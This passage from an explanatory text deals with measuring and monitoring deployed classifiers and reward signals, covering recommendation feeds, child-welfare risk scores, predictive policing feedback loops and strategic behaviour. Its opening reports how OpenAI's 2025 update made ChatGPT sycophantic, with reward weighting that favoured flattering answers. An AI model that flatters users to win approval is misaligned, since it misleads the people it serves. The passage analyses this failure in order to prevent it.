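In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the update. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may sometimes have made the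 sycophancy worse.

A small change in weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will then push the model towards flattery in every conversation of this kind.

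Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. In hindsight, it said, the testers had noticed something important. The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers at the time. In an earlier statement, on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

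### Disagreement and second thoughts

Thumbs-up ratings combine the opinions of people who want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A nine times out of ten, while the other 40% prefer answer B nine times out of ten. Across all raters, A wins 58% of comparisons, which gives a score difference of 0.32 in log-odds. The difference would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A 58% of the time. A system that always selects the higher-scoring answer will show A to everyone, including the 40% who strongly prefer B.

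Scores can also hide a disagreement completely. If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair despite the clear majorities. Developers can detect both problems by recording who made each judgement and comparing the model's predictions with each group's choices. If the disagreement is real, developers have to decide whose preferences should count, and collecting more comparisons won't settle that.

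One person's judgements can also conflict. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. Enjoyment ratings taken straight after reading would therefore have favoured the recommendations that left people worse off by their own account.

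Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build an ideal feed for an imaginary user, participants chose more reliable sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. They also included posts that the imaginary user would find entertaining or relevant. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't show how common the gap is. People may also be stricter about a stranger's feed than about their own.

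Even a considered choice can mislead a reward model about what a person values. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that treats her choice as a matter of taste would serve more vegetables. The researchers prove that a learning method can give high scores to things that are only a means to an end if it assumes that people choose based on immediate benefits when they choose based on expected future ones.

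Optimising such scores can have severe consequences. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an agent takes 100 steps on average to reach a preparatory stage, where it loses 1 point. On the next step it reaches the goal, earns 20 points and starts again, so it averages 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. If the learned reward gives the preparatory stage +1 instead of −1, the agent can collect more by staying there permanently. It then earns 1 point a step by the learned reward but loses 1 by the true one. The health programme could have a milder problem of this kind if nurses preferred care plans with many phone calls because calls usually help. A system trained on their choices might schedule calls that benefit nobody.

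### Classifiers that read a written policy

A developer can write down what people want, instead of inferring it from their choices, and have a language model apply it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and the text to classify, and returns a decision with its reasoning. When the definition of a category changes, the developer only edits the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier needs new labels and retraining. OpenAI concedes in its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run on every piece of content.

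Researchers have used the same idea to rank social media posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) had a language model rate posts on X against eight categories of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, and used the ratings to reorder them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five other approaches on Facebook, Reddit and X. In a six-month experiment around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five or to the platforms' ordinary ranking.

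One approach moved up posts that expressed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and a second also moved down insults and outrage. A third inserted news from credible sources. A fourth showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and a fifth showed political posts that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. It handles disagreement between the parties by excluding posts expected to appeal to only one of them.

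Taken together, the five approaches reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Users spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 20 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Whether the feeds were an improvement depends on whether the goal is less hostility between parties or a better experience for users.

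Only two of the five approaches, the news feed and the one that moved constructive posts up and insults down, individually reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. With about 1,400 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that these two were better than the others.

Users can also choose the values themselves. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model rate posts for 19 values and let people set a weight for each one. The resulting order had almost nothing in common with the engagement-based order. In blind tests, people could tell which of two feeds followed their settings 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who adjusts many settings may therefore have trouble noticing when the system misapplies them.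 Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the researchers also worry that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes.

When a written policy defines the objective, the mismatch is between the policy's wording and the target construct. The health programme's managers might tell a model to select "patients who have trouble taking their medication". That wording covers a man whose daughter fills his pill box every week, although a nurse would add little. It may miss a woman who has quietly stopped her tablets because of side effects, since she has no trouble taking them. The model could apply the wording correctly and still choose the wrong patients. It could also interpret "trouble" more broadly than the managers intended, which would be an error of interpretation rather than a fault in their aim.

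The managers can separate these two errors with a sample of 200 patients. One group of nurses decides who should get a visit without seeing the policy, a second group applies the policy as written, and so does the model. Suppose the first group selects 60 patients, the second selects 85, and the model agrees with the second group on 190 of the 200. The model then applies the policy much as people do, and the policy is too broad. If the second group instead selects nearly the same 60 patients as the first and the model selects 85, the wording works for nurses but not for the model. The managers could then add worked examples or try another model. They should test any change on different patients.

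## Measuring outcomes after deployment and deciding when to withdraw

Even if the model and the nurses agreed about every patient, the managers would not know whether the visits now keep more people out of hospital. Accuracy only measures how well predictions match a label. It would be just as high if doctors already chose the same patients without the model, or if they ignored its scores. To learn whether decisions have improved, the managers need to compare them with decisions that staff make without the score, and the fairest way is to assign patients at random to one system or the other.

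### Planning a randomised test

The managers could divide their patients at random into two halves and give each half the same number of places. Doctors would see the model's scores for only one half. The managers would compare the halves on an outcome the model was not trained to predict, because a test on the label would have the same faults as the label. If the model was trained on nurses' comparisons, emergency admissions would be a suitable outcome.

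They also need to work out the sample size in advance. In the earlier example, visits prevented 5 admissions per 1,000 patients when frail patients got the 100 places and 15 when forgetful patients did. A score that moved every place from the first group to the second would lower admissions from 9.5% to 8.5%. A trial would need about 12,800 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

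Most of those patients would get the same care either way, so they mainly add noise. If the managers instead randomised visits among forgetful patients, whose admission rate should fall from 30% to 15% with visits, they would need only about 120 patients in each group. This smaller trial would show whether visits help forgetful patients, but not whether doctors who see the score would choose those patients for visits.

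A stopping rule prevents the managers from ending the trial when the figures happen to look good. If they test the results five times at the 5% significance level, a score with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. Lowering the level to about 1.6% for each test brings the overall chance back to 5%. The managers may reasonably stop the trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to declare success.

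### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's removal to foster care within two years.

The trial lasted 17 months and included 4,681 children. The researchers randomised households rather than individual reports, and each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Otherwise, families with more reports would have been more likely to have had a team that saw the score.

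The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which the model had never used. The researchers built a "harm index", measured in standard deviations (SD), from six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect.

| Outcome per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 SD | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
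| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Chance of being in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

All six components fell, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers specified the components in advance, but not the index or the analysis of the worst 1%. The effect on the index is twice its standard error, so even if the true effect is 0.05, an identical trial would have only about an even chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, a fault kept the team from seeing it. Those children fared about as well as the control group, which supports a real effect.

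The teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, than the children the control group decided not to investigate. Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams got better at recognising which families did not need an investigation. They suggest that the score summarised a family's history, so workers could concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events in their notes.

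*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different pattern in a Northampton County trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These reports are harder to interpret than hospital visits, because a child who has left home may have fewer chances to be the subject of a new report.

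### What staff do with a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings where staff discussed 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado. Some teams had access to a similar score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later left home, but the workers discussed only the score.

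When a score matched their judgement, the workers accepted it without question. When it differed, they usually discounted it, saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to certain risk factors, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were sound, since the model's inputs did not include the current allegation. Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20, and Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

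That finding alone doesn't make the tool useless. The Colorado trial also found almost no relationship between scores and investigations, yet children's outcomes improved. When staff see the score may also matter. Teams in the trial looked at it before they deliberated, while the Douglas County teams had instructions to reach an initial view first. Neither study tested the effect of this difference, but an organisation could do so by randomising when staff see the score and recording their judgement before and after.

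### Short-term substitutes for slow outcomes

When an outcome takes years to appear or is rarely recorded, a surrogate outcome that is quicker or easier to observe can stand in for it. In the Colorado trial, doctors' explicit diagnoses of maltreatment were too rare to use alone, at 0.012 per child, and such diagnoses are known to miss many cases. The researchers therefore also counted visits that earlier studies had linked to maltreatment, such as those for injuries and avoidable emergencies.

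They checked the index in several ways. Its components tended to rise and fall together, and children who went into foster care scored 0.46 SD higher than the rest. Most children with a maltreatment diagnosis were also in the worst 1%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the diagnosis is one of the six components and standardising them gives a rare event a large weight.

New reports to the hotline are easier to count but depend on who happens to see the child. In the trial they fell by about 5%. Reports from the police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5%, while those from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills regard the number of new reports as a noisy measure of children's welfare.

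A surrogate can predict the slow outcome well and still be a poor guide to a decision's effect on it. Suppose 10% of patients who collect all their prescriptions go into hospital within two years, compared with 30% of those who don't. Visits raise the share who collect them all from 50% to 70%. If collection fully explained the difference, admissions would fall from 20% to 16%. But suppose the managers wait two years and find that admissions fell only to 19%. The benefit predicted from the surrogate was then four times the actual one, perhaps because nurses picked up tablets that patients never took.

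To validate collection as a surrogate for admissions, the managers need trials that measured both, so they can check whether the programmes that raised collection most also reduced admissions most. One trial with a long follow-up is a start, but it can't establish a pattern across programmes. The managers should also repeat the check if collection becomes a target, since clinics could raise it by posting tablets to everyone.

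### When a classifier changes its own data

A trial measures a score's effect during one period, but using the score also changes the records used to train later versions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. Each year the police send every patrol to the district with more records, and officers log 100 new incidents there. Patrols in B would have found just as much crime, but none are sent. After one year the records are 160 and 40, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After two years they are 260 and 40, and A's share is 87%. The prediction that A will have more recorded crime comes true every year, so an accuracy test would not reveal that the districts have equal crime.

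A less extreme rule can also fail. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a single officer who visits each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. If the districts have equal crime, A's long-run share is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If A started with 60 records and the other district with 40, A's long-run share would average 60% and usually fall between 50% and 70%, so collecting more records would never reveal that the districts are alike. If the officer's chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, all the visits eventually go to the second.

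Residents' reports weaken this loop because they don't depend on patrols. By the paper's formula, if reports have a tenth of the weight in the records, the district with 11% gets 62% of visits. If they have half the weight, it gets 54%, close to its 52% share of crime. This assumes people in both districts are equally likely to report crime. The police can also correct for their own patrols by counting incidents per visit instead of in total, as long as they keep visiting both districts.

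*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive policing and traditional "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods. A short trial could therefore favour a system that does worse over several years.

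### Stable points

A model is at a stable point when it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the new data give no reason to change the model, even if a different model would perform better once deployed.

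Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to a broad class of continually updating algorithms. The child-welfare hotline never settled, swinging between 300 and 600 new reports a year, because a small change in its ranking redirected every investigation.

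Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple formula for a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes, and each predicted minute adds half a minute because the platform displays the video more prominently. A prediction of 10 minutes leads to 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes of watching. Retraining lowers the prediction to 7, which leads to 5.5, and the predictions approach

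stable prediction = s / (1 − b) = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes,

where s is the part that doesn't depend on the model and b is the strength of the feedback. The prediction is now exactly right, although only half of the 4 minutes reflects quality.

If b is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit, from 10 to 17 to 27.5. Developers can prevent this with a penalty d on large predictions, which changes the stable prediction to s / (1 + d − b). With d = 2, it is 1.33 minutes. People would actually watch for 4 minutes, but the prediction is too low by the same factor for every video, so the ranking still follows quality.

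The ranking can fail if feedback varies between videos. Without a penalty, a video with s = 1.5 and b = 0.7 settles at 5 minutes, ahead of the better video at 4. Also, s is only the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, and a misleading title would raise it just as good content would.

A platform can also lower its loss by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) gives an extreme example. In its model, people decide whether to follow a rule, knowing how a classifier will treat a noisy signal of what they did. The most accurate classifier that rewards strong signals of compliance is right 78.7% of the time, and 81% of people comply. An agency that cared only about accuracy would instead choose a classifier that rewards only the weakest signals, which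 is right 80.1% of the time because 87% of people then break the rule, making behaviour more uniform.

### People who adapt to the classifier

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision. Some changes are real improvements. A loan applicant who earns more can repay more easily, while one who overstates their income on the form only looks more creditworthy.

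*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a classifier uses only features that cause the outcome. Suppose applicants who earn over $40,000 always repay and those who earn under $30,000 never do. For those in between, repayment depends on family support, which the lender can't see. If the lender requires $40,000, it turns away some people who would have repaid. But if everyone in the middle can and does raise their income to $40,000, all of them will repay and the errors disappear. If the lender also rewards a college degree, which is only correlated with family support, some applicants will get the degree instead and then default.

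The paper proves a general version of this result for cases where the uncertain range is limited and people are willing to make enough effort to leave it. Even without those conditions, the loss of the best causal classifier stays within a fixed bound after people adapt, which isn't guaranteed for a classifier that also uses other features. But by using only causal features, the lender gives up information that might have helped before anyone adapted. Applicants may lose too, because the stricter rule approves fewer of them at first. They gain overall only if a loan they can't repay would hurt them badly enough. The experiments used simulated or partly simulated data, and a real lender would first have to find out which features are causal.

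Many models of strategic behaviour assume that people adapt if and only if doing so leaves them better off. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a classifier can fail when this assumption is wrong. Suppose a bank wants to accept applicants with credit scores of at least 600, but raises its cut-off to 620 because it expects everyone within 20 points of the cut-off to game the system. It then wrongly rejects an honest applicant with a score of 610, an error the paper calls over-defence. The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when people manipulate their data more than the bank expected because they overestimate their chances or strongly fear rejection.

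On six datasets, classifiers built for rational people lost between 5.5 and 8.4 points of accuracy when simulated people behaved less rationally. On census data about income, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.4%. A classifier that accounted for psychological biases reached 81.5% with the less rational people, but only 75.3% with rational ones. The simulated people had the kinds of bias that classifier assumes, so its advantage may be smaller with real applicants. A lender could instead record how applications change after it announces a new rule, and then check whether the people who changed them repay.

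### A monitoring plan

The organisation should decide before launch what it will measure and what it will do about the results. Suppose the health programme has grown to 50,000 patients. Its plan might look like this, though the managers would adjust the limits to their own costs and numbers.

| What to track | How often | Finding that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in inputs and scores | Weekly | The share of patients above the threshold changes by a quarter | Suspend the score until staff find the cause |
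| The label, among patients without visits | Quarterly | Of 400 patients with scores near 30%, fewer than 25% or more than 35% have the outcome | Retrain |
| Nurses' assessments, made without seeing the score | Twice a year | At the same score, one group's need is clearly higher | Restrict the score to an advisory role and look for a better label |
| Overrides by staff | Monthly | The rate doubles, or patients whom staff add benefit more than those they remove | Interview staff, then retrain or restrict |
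| Appeals by patients | Monthly | More than a fifth succeed, or successes cluster in one group | Correct the decisions and review the rule |
| Admissions in a randomised comparison | Yearly | The results show harm, or rule out a worthwhile benefit | Withdraw |

Drift is a change over time in the cases or in how their features relate to the outcome. A sudden change in the scores may instead come from a software fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2022) studied a hotline tool that, after its launch, showed call workers wrong risk scores because of a technical glitch. Weekly checks of the inputs can reveal such a fault long before any outcomes are known.

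The label needs a comparison group because a visit that prevents the predicted outcome makes an accurate prediction look wrong. To create one, the programme can leave a small random share of patients near the threshold without visits. Overrides also need follow-up, since a low override rate may mean that the score is good or that staff have stopped thinking about it. Only the outcomes of the cases staff changed can help distinguish the two. Few appeals may also mean that patients don't know they can appeal.

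Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Six checks run every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce between three and four false alarms a year. For most findings, the managers should confirm the result on new cases before they retrain or withdraw anything. They shouldn't wait for confirmation when the possible harm is serious and suspending the score would cause little disruption.

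Retraining makes sense when the label is still sound but the patients or their care have changed. It can't fix a poor label, and in a feedback loop like the one between the two districts it makes the problem worse. A poor label should be replaced. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) stopped predicting new reports in later versions of its family screening tool because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. Restricting a classifier's use makes sense when it works for some groups or decisions but not others.

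Managers should withdraw a classifier when no available label follows the goal closely enough, or when staff do as well without the score. The plan should name who can order withdrawal and describe what staff will do instead. This fallback can be biased too, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers, so managers should test it by the same measures as the classifier.

Organisations can keep a classifier for years because nobody has to decide whether to stop using it. Epic's original sepsis alert, for example, stayed in wide use for years after the Michigan test. The programme's managers could set an end date for the score when they launch it, and renew it only if the latest randomised comparison shows that it prevents enough admissions to justify its cost.
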